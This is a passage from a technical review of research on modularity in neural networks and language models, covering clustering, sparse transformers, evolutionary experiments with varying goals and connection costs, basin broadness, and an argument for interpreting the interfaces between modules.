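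Pochinkov and colleagues also selected neurons in untrained copies of the two models, with random weights, and compared how much the sets of neurons for different topics overlapped. The overlaps were surprisingly similar to those in the trained models. They take this as evidence that networks start out with some useful structure, which training refines. A simpler explanation is that similar inputs activate similar neurons in any network. Two pictures of fish have similar pixel values, and random weights will turn them into similar activations. Training did change some overlaps, such as increasing the one between two classes of vehicles. Still, part of what looks like specialisation in a trained network may just reflect similarities between the inputs.

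### Masks and local specialisation

Scoring neurons by their activity assumes that a network needs its most active neurons. A differentiable weight mask avoids this assumption. It multiplies every weight by a number between 0 and 1. The weights stay fixed while training adjusts these numbers to find a small set of weights that can do a chosen task. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* cites an early example, *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, in which Csordás and colleagues (2021) used such masks to look for functional modules.

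However, a search for a subnetwork may create an ability instead of finding one. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* describes work by Wortsman and colleagues (2020), who kept a network's random weights fixed and still found a subnetwork that performed well on each task. Finding a subnetwork that performs well on Python is therefore weak evidence that the original model had a Python module. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much of the ability comes from the search.

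*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) first divided a network's neurons into clusters, then automatically tested the clusters for specialisation. It found that the clusters aligned with local specialisation. It recommended its methods for finding groups of neurons that deserve a closer look, but warned that understanding what those groups do would take more work.

Which neurons are grouped together depends on the clustering method. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, methods based on responses to inputs usually agreed with one another, as did methods based on effects on outputs, but the two types agreed little. A set of neurons chosen by activity may therefore include many whose removal does not affect performance on the task.

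### Module discovery in language models

More recent studies have looked for modules throughout a language model without first choosing two abilities to separate. They differ in what they count as a module and what they compare it with.

Choenni, Shutova and Garrette (2024), in *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks*, treated a subnetwork for a particular language as a module. They studied XLM-R, a multilingual model, and estimated how much each prediction depended on training examples in the same language and how much on examples in others. They compared a model whose language subnetworks they fine-tuned separately with one that had no such treatment. Specialised subnetworks arose even without the separate fine-tuning. That fine-tuning, which other researchers had proposed to make models more modular, sometimes made the subnetworks less specialised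 because they shared more across languages.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, define a module as a set of neurons together with a set of texts on which those neurons are unusually active. Every neuron and every text belongs to exactly one module. If module k has |Uₖ| neurons and |Sₖ| texts, their method, ULCMOD, searches for the division into K modules with the highest value of

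(average activation inside the modules) × K / Σₖ 1/(|Uₖ| |Sₖ|)

The average covers every neuron-text pair in the same module, after activations are normalised to make different neurons comparable. The rest of the formula is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, which is low if any module is tiny. Without this term, the search might produce one huge module and many trivial ones. The algorithm starts from a rough clustering, moves each neuron to the module where it raises the score most, does the same for each text, and repeats until nothing moves.

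Yu and colleagues applied ULCMOD to three Qwen2.5 models. On the largest, which has about seven billion parameters, ULCMOD scored 64.6 with five modules, and the best of five standard clustering methods scored 43.9. This comparison is between algorithms, and only ULCMOD was designed to maximise the score, so its higher score is not evidence that the model is more modular than expected by chance. The score on shuffled activations would be a better control, for the same reason that a raw Q score needs one.

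The modules also correspond to topics by design. Each neuron has to join one module, even if the model needs it for every kind of text, so a step that all topics share would end up split between modules. Yu and colleagues say that this assignment captures only a neuron's primary function and that one can look for its other functions afterwards. But with only one function recorded per neuron, it is hard to tell from the partition alone whether the modules are separate.

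Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, use much larger units. They call each weight matrix a module, but their closest equivalent to a module in the usual sense is a group of matrices that serve similar skills, which they call a community. They took 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and asked ChatGPT which skills, such as working memory or planning, each question required. They then pruned a model separately for each set and recorded what share of each matrix survived. They combined these results with the skill labels to link skills to matrices, and used a clustering algorithm to group matrices with similar links.

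In three Llama models, the communities differed significantly in their mix of skills. But when Bhandari and colleagues clustered the skills by the matrices each relied on, the clusters did not match psychologists' categories, such as memory and social cognition.

Bhandari and colleagues tested whether the communities matter by fine-tuning only the matrices in the community associated with a set of skills. They compared this with fine-tuning the same number of randomly chosen matrices, all of the matrices, or none. Fine-tuning the community changed the weights the most, but its accuracy was not clearly better than that of the random selection. Fine-tuning all of the matrices gave the highest accuracy. They conclude that skills depend on interactions across the whole model.

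The random selection is a good control, but fine-tuning is an indirect test of where a skill is, because matrices that had little to do with the skill may be able to learn it. Removing each community, and separately a random set of the same size, would show more directly whether the model relied on that community.

### Training a network to form clusters

All of these studies looked for modules in networks that nobody had trained to be modular. If clusters in the weights lead to separate functions, then training a network to form clusters should make its parts more specialised. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* tested this in 2025. It measures the clusterability of a layer as

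C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

If the layer has k equal clusters and its weights are arranged at random, C is about 1/k. When spectral clustering divided an ordinary image classifier into two clusters, C was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) also describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

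The researchers then trained networks to minimise

L − λC

where L is the ordinary training loss and λ sets how much clusterability counts. They did not need to find natural clusters first. They divided each layer into four equal blocks of neighbouring neurons, and training arranged the weights to suit. Clusters from an algorithm gave a slightly better start, but the advantage did not last.

They tried this on small image classifiers and on a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia on Wikipedia text, and Gemma on chemistry questions. The transformer could solve its task completely with every component fully divided into clusters, so at least on this small task, good performance did not require connections between clusters.

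To find out what each cluster did, the researchers switched it off to test whether it was necessary, and switched off all the others to test whether it was sufficient. In a classifier trained on ten kinds of image, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. Another could recognise ships and also helped with aeroplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have pointed fronts.

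The clusters of a classifier trained in the ordinary way also mattered more for some kinds of image than for others. This would be true of almost any large group of neurons, so a difference between classes is not enough to show specialisation. In Gemma, the clusters hardly specialised in different areas of chemistry, whether or not the training had rewarded clusterability. The model trained for clusterability also performed worse.

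GPT-2 was a partial exception. In the model trained for clusterability, usually only one or two of the four clusters could predict a given answer alone, while in the ordinary model three or four often could. This comparison seems to leave out answers that no single cluster could predict. In another test, on one layer of the clustered model, such answers made up 80% of the total. The training may therefore have made the clusters less interchangeable without making them self-sufficient.

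*Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), an earlier version of this work, sounded more optimistic. It reported that clusters learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the ten kinds of image. The 2025 comparison with ordinary networks supported the claim about size. The researchers repeatedly deleted connections that made no difference to a given label and counted the remaining parameters. On average, the circuits in the ordinary classifier had 61.25% more parameters than those in the clustered one, so clustering made them about 38% smaller.

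This was probably not just because the penalty had deleted some weights. Only 1,024 of the classifier's 271,424 parameters connected different clusters. Removing all of these would have made the network less than 0.4% smaller, so training must have reorganised the circuits in some other way. The researchers measured circuit size only in simple image classifiers, because the method takes too much computation for larger models.

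### Inferring function from structure

It is easy to build a network with perfect clusters but no separation of function. One example is a network made of four complete image classifiers that vote on the answer. No connections run between the classifiers, so C is 1, but all four do the same work, and removing any one of them has little effect on any class. Functions can also be separate without separate clusters. In the pair of neurons that tracked temperature and humidity, the two computations were separate, but both neurons took part in each.

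A network's structure still gives some evidence of its function. Pochinkov and colleagues also used MoEfication to group neurons by the similarity of their incoming weights alone, then compared these groups with the neurons they had selected for each topic. The match was stronger in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. Researchers can therefore use weights to choose which neurons to examine, but they have to run the network to find out what those neurons do.

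Separating parts of a network sometimes makes them specialise. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which two sparsely connected parts came to do different jobs. It also describes work on systems that combine several parallel parts, which perform well when the parts specialise. However, training the whole system on its final output is not enough to make them specialise. Limiting the connections between parts may lead to specialisation only when the task divides into pieces that suit the parts.

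The clusters in the 2025 study may also have specialised in something the researchers did not test. The tests looked for specialisation by topic, comparing kinds of image and areas of chemistry. If one cluster detected edges and another combined them into shapes, trucks, ships and birds would all require both clusters, and the tests would have found no specialisation. The researchers suggest that they may have looked at the wrong level of detail, and propose a method for discovering subtasks automatically instead of listing them in advance.

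## Why training might produce modules

Bodies have separate organs, and many smaller biological parts are separable too. John Wentworth's *Evolution of Modularity* (2019) points out that a protein's subunits can keep their function when fused to other proteins, and that a bacterium given a different receptor circuit will follow a different chemical. Genetic algorithms imitate evolution on a computer, but the small neural networks they produce usually have no clear division into parts.

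In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) argue that networks become tangled partly because non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones and usually perform slightly better. Even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because two modules can be connected in so many ways that at least one nearly always improves performance. Something must have pushed biological evolution toward modularity. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error, may involve a similar push, since Filan found at least some clustering in networks trained this way.

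### What a selection theorem would prove

The AI Safety Camp team hoped to settle this question with a selection theorem, which would prove that a certain kind of training on a certain kind of task produces systems with a certain structure. The theorem would have to show that training favors modular solutions over non-modular ones that score just as well, not just that a modular solution exists.

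With such a theorem, researchers could tell from a training set-up whether to expect modules, or change the set-up to get them. The team's most ambitious idea was to train an agent to move around a small two-dimensional world while the agent's objective kept changing but the navigation skills it needed stayed the same. The agent might then develop a separate part that held the objective. The team called this idea vague and many months away, if it was feasible at all.

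### Modularly varying goals

The idea of a changing objective came from biology. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved tiny networks to recognize patterns on a "retina" four pixels wide and two pixels high. Certain patterns counted as objects on the left half and others on the right. When the task was always to report whether both halves contained an object ("L and R"), the resulting networks were not modular.

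Kashtan and Alon then alternated the task between "L and R" and "L or R". They reported that the networks now evolved two modules, one for each side of the retina, and a small final part that combined their outputs. Only the final part had to change when the task did. Biologists call such tasks modularly varying goals because one subtask changes while the others stay fixed.

They found the same effect in logic circuits. Under the fixed goal (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z), evolution typically produced a compact, non-modular circuit, with 10 gates in one example. When the goal's middle operator switched between AND and OR every 20 generations, a typical circuit had 11 gates in three modules, two for the XORs and one for the AND or OR. The modular design was slightly larger but easier to adapt.

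Changing the goal also made evolution faster. In later simulations, the speedup grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time a task took under a fixed goal. By that rule, a task that takes 100 times as long under a fixed goal gets about 25 times the speedup.

### A case that can be solved exactly

The 2009 paper proves a small selection theorem for a system much simpler than a neural network. The system is a table of numbers A that turns a list of inputs v into a list of outputs Av. A goal specifies the desired outputs u for certain inputs. With one example per goal, the fitness is, apart from a constant,

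F = −|Av − u|² − ε Σ aᵢⱼ²

The first term penalises wrong outputs, and the second lightly penalises large entries in the table. A is modular if it splits into blocks, so that each group of outputs depends only on its own group of inputs.

Suppose the inputs (1, 1) should produce the outputs (1, 1). The first row of A then only has to satisfy a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1, which has a line of solutions. The modular solution is (1, 0), but (½, ½) has a lower penalty because its squares add up to ½ instead of 1. Evolution under this fixed goal therefore produces a table in which both outputs depend on both inputs.

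Now let the goal alternate with a second one, in which (1, −1) should produce (1, −1). The second goal requires a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 1. The two lines cross only at (1, 0), so evolution zigzags between them until it reaches the modular solution. The second row works the same way.

The example also explains the speedup. Under a fixed goal, evolution reaches the line quickly and then moves slowly along it towards the optimum, which takes time proportional to 1/ε. In general, with N inputs and k examples per goal, N − k of the N directions in each row are almost flat. Switching between goals removes all the flat directions if the goals together contain N independent examples.

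Goals that vary at random do not help, because usually no table satisfies all of them and evolution ends up with a poor compromise. If the goals stop changing, modularity decays over a time of about 1/ε.

However, the change of goal is not really essential in the two-by-two example. A single fixed goal that included both examples would pick out the same modular table. Kashtan and colleagues describe the second goal as providing "extra information". The example shows that evolution finds a modular solution when no other solution fits the examples well. This is less encouraging for large neural networks, which can usually fit their training data in many ways.

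### What counts as a modular change of task

The 2005 experiments relied on an intuitive sense of which changes are modular, so the camp team wrote a definition. Let L₁ and L₂ be the training losses for two tasks. The change from L₁ to L₂ is modular if there are two possible networks, N₁ and N₂, such that

- N₁ does well on L₁ and N₂ does well on L₂, and
- N₁ and N₂ have the same values for all their parameters except those in a single submodule.

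For the time being, "does well" meant reaching the lowest possible loss, in a network with far more parameters than it needs.

The team expected such changes to favour modular networks because searching is harder when there are more parameters to change. A tangled network might need to adjust nearly all of its parameters after a switch, while a modular network can adjust only the submodule that has to change, which might contain a tenth of them.

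A commenter noticed that the definition is too broad. Networks can often do a task with, say, 10% of their parameters. N₁ and N₂ could then share the unused 90% and differ only in the rest, so any two tasks would count as modular variants of each other.

A natural repair would be to ignore idle parameters, but they have to be identified in each network separately. Suppose a large network contains a complete solver for chess, another for translation, and one weight that determines which of them reaches the output. Changing that weight switches the network between two unrelated tasks. The two versions share no working parts, but no parameter is idle in both, so ignoring only the parameters that are idle in both would remove nothing. The team rejected one proposed repair and thought another more promising, perhaps with an information-based measure of how relevant a module is to the output, but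 did not settle on a new definition.

### The failed replication

When the camp team tried to reproduce the retina result, its networks were non-modular whether the goal was fixed or alternating. The team had used a simpler rule than Kashtan and Alon for choosing which networks reproduced, but trying other selection rules, mutation rates and population sizes made no difference. It had not yet tried the logic circuits and was working on a closer copy of the original experiment. Still, it argued that an effect general enough to explain modularity in nature should survive small changes to the set-up.

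The team suggested that its search may have been unable to find modular solutions, or that repeating the same switch may have selected for tangled networks finely tuned to that switch. Modular networks should cope well with many changes that leave the subtasks unchanged, but a tangled network might cope just as well with one particular change.

The second explanation is plausible for the retina task, though probably not because tangled networks adapt better. Suppose the left and right modules each output 1 if they detect an object and −1 if they don't, and a final neuron adds the two outputs and a constant b. If a positive total means yes, the network computes "L and R" when b is −1 and "L or R" when b is 1. Switching between these tasks requires changing only one number in the modular network, which is the minimum for any network. A tangled network could also switch by changing one number,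 and there are far more tangled networks than modular ones.

Other evidence suggests that the original effect is real but fragile. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used almost the same retina task and found that alternating goals did increase modularity, though less when the goals changed slowly. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, add that the effect can fail to appear in other types of network. The camp team did not list the rate of switching among the settings they varied, so a poor choice of rate is a third possible explanation.

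To prevent fine-tuning, the team proposed never showing a network the same task twice. In one version, the network sees pictures of two handwritten digits, M₁ and M₂, and must output a × M₁ + b × M₂. The experimenter changes a and b from time to time without giving them to the network as inputs. Recognising the digits remains useful, but no change ever recurs. The team thought this might produce modules without any other pressure, but that training might also fail to keep up with the changes.

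### Several behaviours from one set of weights

One commenter on the team's work imagined a microbe that lives for a week, so that some generations are born in summer and others in winter. Evolution could produce a season sensor that triggers the right behaviour, so it would not have to rebuild the microbe twice a year. The networks in the retina experiment have no such sensor, because their inputs do not indicate whether the current task is "and" or "or".

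Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, studied a similar situation in simulated gene networks, where the same genes had to produce different patterns of activity under different conditions. Modularity evolved because it allowed new patterns to arise without disturbing the old ones. This explanation does not require a goal that keeps changing. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* likewise found that selecting for a second activity pattern raised modularity, and more so in sparser networks.

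Language models are closer to this case than to the retina experiment. The same weights have to handle both code and poetry, and the text usually shows which is needed. If the explanation carries over, modules should appear where two behaviours share most of their steps and differ in a few.

The effect depends on details of the simulation. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* alternated between targets instead of selecting for them simultaneously, and modularity did not evolve under any of the settings tested. It also did not evolve when only half of the relevant genes had alternating targets. The model differed from Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's in other ways too, such as how it represented gene activity, so the alternation may not be why modularity did not evolve.

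### A cost on connections

Connections between neurons take material, energy and space, so natural selection should favour brains with fewer and shorter connections. Clune and colleagues tested whether modularity might be a by-product of this selection, an explanation that works even if the task never changes.

They evolved networks on the retina task for 25,000 generations, with 50 runs for each condition. In one condition, selection depended only on performance. In the other, it also favoured networks with a low connection cost, which was normally the sum of the squared lengths of all the connections. Performance mattered more, because the cost affected selection only 25% of the time. Percentages in the table are shares of runs, and the other results are medians.

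| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Q score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues suggest that the extra constraint improved performance because smaller networks have fewer parameters to optimise. They also found perfect solutions at every level of modularity, which helps explain why selecting for performance alone did not lead to modular networks.

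The result held when the cost was the number of connections instead of their length, and when the experimenters shuffled the positions of the inputs. Deleting connections at random did not have the same effect, since networks without a connection cost did not become modular even when mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them.

The results on adaptation are harder to interpret. Networks with a connection cost were smaller as well as more modular, and the cost still applied after the task changed. Their smaller size or the continuing cost could have helped them adapt. Comparing modular and non-modular networks with the same number of connections would be more informative.

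Connection costs also raised modularity on a task with no natural parts, in which the network had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on. The increase was smaller than on the ordinary retina task. Clusters produced by a connection cost therefore do not prove that the task divides in the same way.

Ellefsen and colleagues evolved neural networks for simulated animals. Over three years, the animals had to learn which foods were poisonous in summer and which in winter, without forgetting one season's foods during the other. Penalizing the number of connections made the networks more modular, and the animals learned faster and forgot less. The advantage shrank when the seasons were longer.

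The camp team doubted that connection costs could be the main cause of modularity throughout biology, since bacteria are modular too and much of their signalling does not obviously involve such costs. It found locality a more convincing explanation. Cells interact mostly with their neighbours, which limits how many can work closely together on one task. Ordinary neural networks have no such limit, because any two neurons in neighbouring layers can be linked equally easily.

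### From connection costs to sparse transformers

Many networks already train with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of their squared weights. The two-by-two example suggests that this penalty does not act as a connection cost. The tangled table has four entries of ½, whose squares add up to 1, while the modular table has two entries of 1, whose squares add up to 2, so weight decay favours the tangled table. A penalty on the sum of absolute values favours neither, because that sum is 2 for both tables. Of the three penalties, only one on the number of connections favours the modular table, which has two connections to the tangled table's four.

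Gradient descent cannot directly minimise the number of connections, because shrinking a weight does not remove a connection until the weight reaches zero. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) adapted connection costs to gradient descent with brain-inspired modular training, which gives each neuron a position in space and penalises long connections. Training then determines the groups, whereas the clusterability term in the 2025 cross-cluster study rewarded groups that the researchers had chosen. But neurons in an ordinary network have no natural positions, and the camp team had asked whether the choice of positions would affect the result.

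Too high a penalty on connections can ruin a network. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that raising this penalty in reinforcement learning agents produced separate modules for moving along the two axes of their world. Raising it further made the agents rely increasingly on information about the goal, until they used nothing else. Past a threshold, their rewards and the sparsity of their networks both collapsed.

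Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, applied a stricter form of sparsity to language models by training transformers in which most weights had to be zero. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of several simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar pretraining loss. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

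Sparse models give up some ability in exchange, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes them as retaining only some capability at modelling language. The comparison at equal loss does not measure this, because a sparse model may need more computation or more parameters to reach that loss. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. The combined network has to predict text well even when some layers come from one model and some from the other. If this works well enough, researchers could use the sparse model to study the dense one.

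The 2026 study also found that a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse transformers have an understandable role, which was not true of the dense models it examined.

These results do not yet establish that sparse transformers are modular, because small circuits can overlap. If two circuits have ten weights each and share eight of them, both are easy to read, but removing one would damage the other. To test for modules, researchers would have to measure how much the circuits for different tasks overlap and how much they affect one another.

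### Broad basins

The camp team also considered whether ordinary training, without added costs or changing tasks, might favour modular solutions because of the shape of the loss. The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights. Each solution sits in a basin where the loss stays low. Training from a random starting point is more likely to find a broad basin than a narrow one, and random variation between batches of examples is less likely to push it out.

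Near the bottom of a basin, the loss is approximately

L = L₀ + ½(λ₁x₁² + λ₂x₂² + …)

where xᵢ is the distance moved in direction i and λᵢ is the curvature in that direction. If we can tolerate an increase of δ in the loss, we can move a distance of √(2δ/λᵢ) in direction i alone. A direction with 10,000 times less curvature is therefore 100 times wider. If moving in some direction does not change the loss at all, the direction is free. The volume of a basin depends on the product of its widths, so even one extra free direction can make it much larger.

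The title of the last post in McDougall's sequence is its conclusion: *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*. A network with output θ₁g₁ + θ₂g₂ illustrates why, where g₁ and g₂ are features of the input and the loss is the squared error. If the features are equal on every training input, only θ₁ + θ₂ matters, so raising θ₁ and lowering θ₂ by the same amount is a free direction, one that leaves the loss unchanged. If the features are orthogonal, meaning that their product averages zero over the data, the data determine both weights, and the loss is more sensitive to the weight of a larger feature. A network with fewer or smaller independent features should therefore have a broader basin.

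To get from features to modules, one has to show that parts which do not interact leave more directions free. Consider two parts with one neuron each, and suppose for simplicity that the neurons only add up their inputs. The first part multiplies its input x₁ by p and then by q, and the second multiplies x₂ by r and then by s. If each part has to output its own input, the four weights must satisfy two equations:

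pq = 1 and rs = 1

Two free directions remain. We can double p and halve q, and separately double r and halve s.

Now let the first neuron also send its activation, px₁, to the second neuron through a fixed link of strength 1, and let the second part have to output x₁ + x₂. There are now three equations:

pq = 1, rs = 1 and ps = 1

The interaction leaves only one free direction, because doubling p now requires halving q and s and doubling r. More generally, when two parts do not interact, an adjustment that is free within one part stays free whatever happens in the other, so the total number of free directions is the sum of those in each part.

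This count does not by itself show that training favors modules. The two networks in the example do different tasks, whereas training selects among solutions to the same task. The result also depends on the link having a fixed strength. If the link has an adjustable weight w, the interacting network has five weights and three equations, which leaves two free directions. The separate parts also have two free directions in that architecture, because w has to stay at zero. Transformers do have fixed links, since the residual stream adds vectors without adjustable weights, but the layers that read from the stream have adjustable weights.

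The two-by-two example from 2009 gives another reason for caution. Under a fixed goal, the modular and tangled solutions lie on the same almost flat line, with identical curvature. Breadth therefore favours neither, and the small penalty on large entries favours the tangled solution. Under alternating goals, the modular solution is favoured because it sits on a steep peak in average fitness, not because its surroundings are flat.

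The camp team tested the link between modularity and breadth on simple networks trained on the retina task and reported, without giving figures, that it seemed to hold up. The team wanted others to repeat the test on larger image networks by nudging the weights of modular and tangled solutions and measuring how quickly the loss rises. Such a test should control for the number of weights in use, since unused weights create free directions, also called degeneracies, in any network. Bushnaq and several co-authors returned to the connection between degeneracies and modularity in 2024.

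### Scale, noise and tasks done in sequence

The team had only one person coding experiments and more ideas than it could test, so in 2022 it published ten ideas and invited others to test them. Two were the never-repeated tasks and the test of breadth. Four more were rerunning the logic circuits, trying different connection costs, comparing measures of modularity on one small network, and building tools to visualise broad basins. The remaining four concerned other possible causes of modularity.

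One possible factor was size, since early evolved networks had 10 to 100 parameters and were rarely modular, while modern networks have far more and sometimes show some modularity. A commenter suggested that solving several small problems separately should be easier than solving one large problem. Bushnaq replied that training does not measure how well each part performs. If one module is excellent and another is terrible, the overall loss is high and training may make the good module worse. But he thought that interactions between all the parameters might become so hard to manage in a large network that training could succeed only by setting many of them to zero. Pochinkov's finding that code and general text were more separable in larger language models fits this prediction, though it relied on pruning, which is an indirect test of how much the parts of a network interact.

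The team also wanted to know how modular networks are before training. In a network with random weights, information might fade after a few steps, leaving distant parts almost independent. Training would then have to build channels between them, and a theory of modularity would have to explain why it builds only a few. Alternatively, every part might influence every other. Training would then have to build boundaries between them, and the theory would have to explain why it does.

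Noise could also lead to modules. Organisms receive far more information than they can use, while many neural networks can fit every detail of their training data, including the errors. The team proposed adding fresh random noise to the images and labels each time a network saw them, in the hope that a network forced to discard information would also drop unnecessary connections. A commenter suggested that noise inside the network might favour modules too. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) offers some support for this, reporting that a training penalty motivated by noise leads to modular connections and makes networks more robust and better at combining what they have learned in new ways.

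The last proposal was to use tasks whose parts come in sequence. In the retina task, the left and right modules can work in parallel without exchanging information. The team suggested a task in which the pattern on the left determines what the network should look for on the right. A world model and a planner would also depend on each other in this way, since the planner needs to know what its actions would lead to. Even if training separated such parts, it would have to leave a channel between them.

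## The argument that interfaces should be studied first

Modules that work together have to pass something to one another. In December 2022, Thane Ruthenis argued in *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* that researchers should study the channels between modules before anything else. He makes the case briefly and mostly by analogy. Broken into premises, it runs as follows:

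1. A trained network contains specialised modules.
2. Modules that cooperate have to exchange messages.
3. The messages have to keep their meaning from one use to the next.
4. If there are very many possible messages, they take on a compositional format, in which each part of a message stands for part of its content.
5. Learning this format costs less than learning every feature separately.
6. Intervening on a channel has few side effects.

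The first four premises concern whether interfaces exist, and the last two concern why they would be worth studying. Ruthenis supports the first premise with an analogy to software and with the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different minds, including ours, converge on the same high-level summaries of the world.

### Three piles of programs

Ruthenis describes three piles of unknown programs to show how much work a shared format would save. The reader has the source code and must find out exactly what each program does. The first pile is in a known language such as Python, so the work may be slow but is straightforward. Someone made the second pile by changing machine code at random until it behaved like useful software. Each of these programs has its own structure, so taking one apart hardly helps with the next. The third pile is in a language that nobody knows. Learning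 it may take as long as working out one of the random programs, but afterwards the task is as easy as with the first pile.

Suppose it takes P hours to work out a random program, P hours to learn the unknown language, and p hours to work out a program in a language one knows. Then working out n random programs takes nP hours, while working out n programs in the unknown language takes P + np hours. If n is 100 and p is a tenth of P, the totals are 100P and 11P hours.

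Ruthenis compares interpretability in general to the random pile. He thinks a channel between modules is more like the pile in an unknown language, where the messages correspond to the programs and their format corresponds to the language.

The time saved depends on p being small. If p were half of P, the hundred programs would take 51P hours instead of 11P. *A framing for interpretability* points out that minified JavaScript, which has been compressed by removing layout and meaningful names, is hard to read even for people who know the language. Similarly, knowing the format of a channel would help, but each message might still take a lot of work to read.

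### The customer and the artist

Ruthenis explains why a format should arise by imagining a customer who can supply various resources and an artist who can make various sculptures. The customer's message picks out one sculpture, and the artist's reply picks out the resources she needs. He defines an interface as a channel on which every message uniquely identifies an action for the receiver to take. Each side therefore needs an interpreter, a rule for turning messages into actions. If they number the sculptures, they have to keep to the same numbering, or the artist will make the wrong one.

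Numbering becomes impractical when there are many sculptures. But sculptures have parts, so the customer can describe them attribute by attribute. Suppose each person in a sculpture has one of 10 expressions and one of 5 heights, so there are 50 possibilities for each person. A code with a word for each expression and each height needs 15 words, however many people the sculpture contains.

| People in the sculpture | Messages to learn if each sculpture has a number | Words to learn if messages list attributes |
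|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 15 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 15 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 15 |

The attribute code also needs a rule about order, such as that the first two words describe the person on the left. Someone who knows the 15 words and the rule can read requests the customer has never sent before, whereas someone who has deciphered 2,499 of the numbers for two-person sculptures still has to work out the last one separately or by elimination.

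The attribute code is easier to learn, but its messages are slightly longer. A number up to 2,500 takes 12 binary digits, while describing two people takes 14, with 4 for each expression and 3 for each height. A narrow channel therefore gives the pair no reason to develop a format, and might even favour numbering. The pressure to develop one has to come from learning. If the artist's training covers only 300 of the 2,500 sculptures, she cannot know what the other 2,200 numbers mean, but she may well have met all 15 words. Compositional formats are thus most likely where a network has to handle many combinations that were rare or absent in its training.

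### Seven channels

Ruthenis expects a capable agent to contain three kinds of module. One is a world model, which he describes as a repository of abstractions. Another is a planner, which he calls general-purpose search. The rest are shards, learned rules of behaviour that each become active only in certain contexts. Since shards can favour incompatible actions, he also expects some mechanism for settling their conflicts. He lists seven interfaces between these parts, in this order:

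| Channel | What it would carry | What reading or editing it would offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. World model to shards | The context that activates each shard | See what triggers a rule, or trigger it with a false context |
| 2. Shards to one another, through the coordination mechanism | How strongly each shard pushes for its action | Identify the competing rules, or suppress one |
| 3. Coordination mechanism to planner | A summary of shard activity that shapes plans | See what a plan is meant to achieve, or change it |
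| 4. World model to planner | The knowledge a plan draws on | See which facts a plan relies on, or substitute others |
| 5. Planner to world model | New abstractions and rules of thumb | See what the system has just worked out, or block it |
| 6. Planner to itself | Earlier thoughts, kept for long-term planning | Read or alter a plan in progress |
| 7. World to agent | The world model as a whole, standing between the world and the parts that make decisions | Read or change what the system represents about its surroundings |

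Ruthenis mentions identifying shards, faking or inhibiting their activations, and reading the system's plans directly. The other entries in the last column follow from what each channel would carry. He is most excited about the fifth and seventh channels because he thinks editing a world model with one format throughout might solve the whole alignment problem. He also considers the planner's messages to itself extremely valuable, though perhaps much harder to decode. The planner might write most of its plans into the world model, in which case those plans would have no separate format.

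He expects no common format on the channel from the world model to the shards, because each shard would learn to read the world model in its own way. The world model itself could still be uniform, just as every book in a library may have a label in the same format while one visitor finds books by the label and another by the colour of the spine. A commenter gave a reason to expect modules to share protocols more: if two modules already communicate, it should be easier for a third to learn their protocol than for all three to learn a new one.

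The list also depends on how one divides the agent. After introspecting about walking, the same commenter suggested that shards might coordinate through something like the locks in a computer program, with one lock per muscle. Alternatively, a shard might write a prediction of the coming movement into the world model, so that a conflicting shard would produce an inconsistency there. In that case, the second channel would run through the world model. The commenter also proposed that shards might be programs stored in memory and executed by a general-purpose part. If so, a researcher looking for shards as separate modules would be looking for the wrong thing.

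### Working software without clear boundaries

Ruthenis assumes that all software consists of modules. A commenter who had spent five years reading the source code of InnoDB, a part of the MySQL database system, disagreed. One InnoDB function has more than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables, even though almost every query uses it and programmers have been improving it for 20 years. The commenter thought code becomes this interconnected by default, because programmers who need a piece of information take it from any existing variables that supply it. A neural network should likewise connect a neuron to any others that provide useful information, unless the architecture forbids it.

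Another commenter replied that 1,500 lines are a small part of the whole program, and that comments in the code divide even this function into five phases. Each of its conditions uses only about four to eight terms, out of hundreds of variables. In truly non-modular code, a condition might use most of them.

The reply is good evidence that the function has parts with distinct jobs, but Ruthenis's argument also requires narrow channels between the parts, and five phases that can all read and change the same hundreds of variables have none. The comments that mark the phases are there for programmers and disappear when the program is compiled, as Parnas's module boundaries may. A network could similarly have specialised parts that communicate through any available route.

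### Private codes

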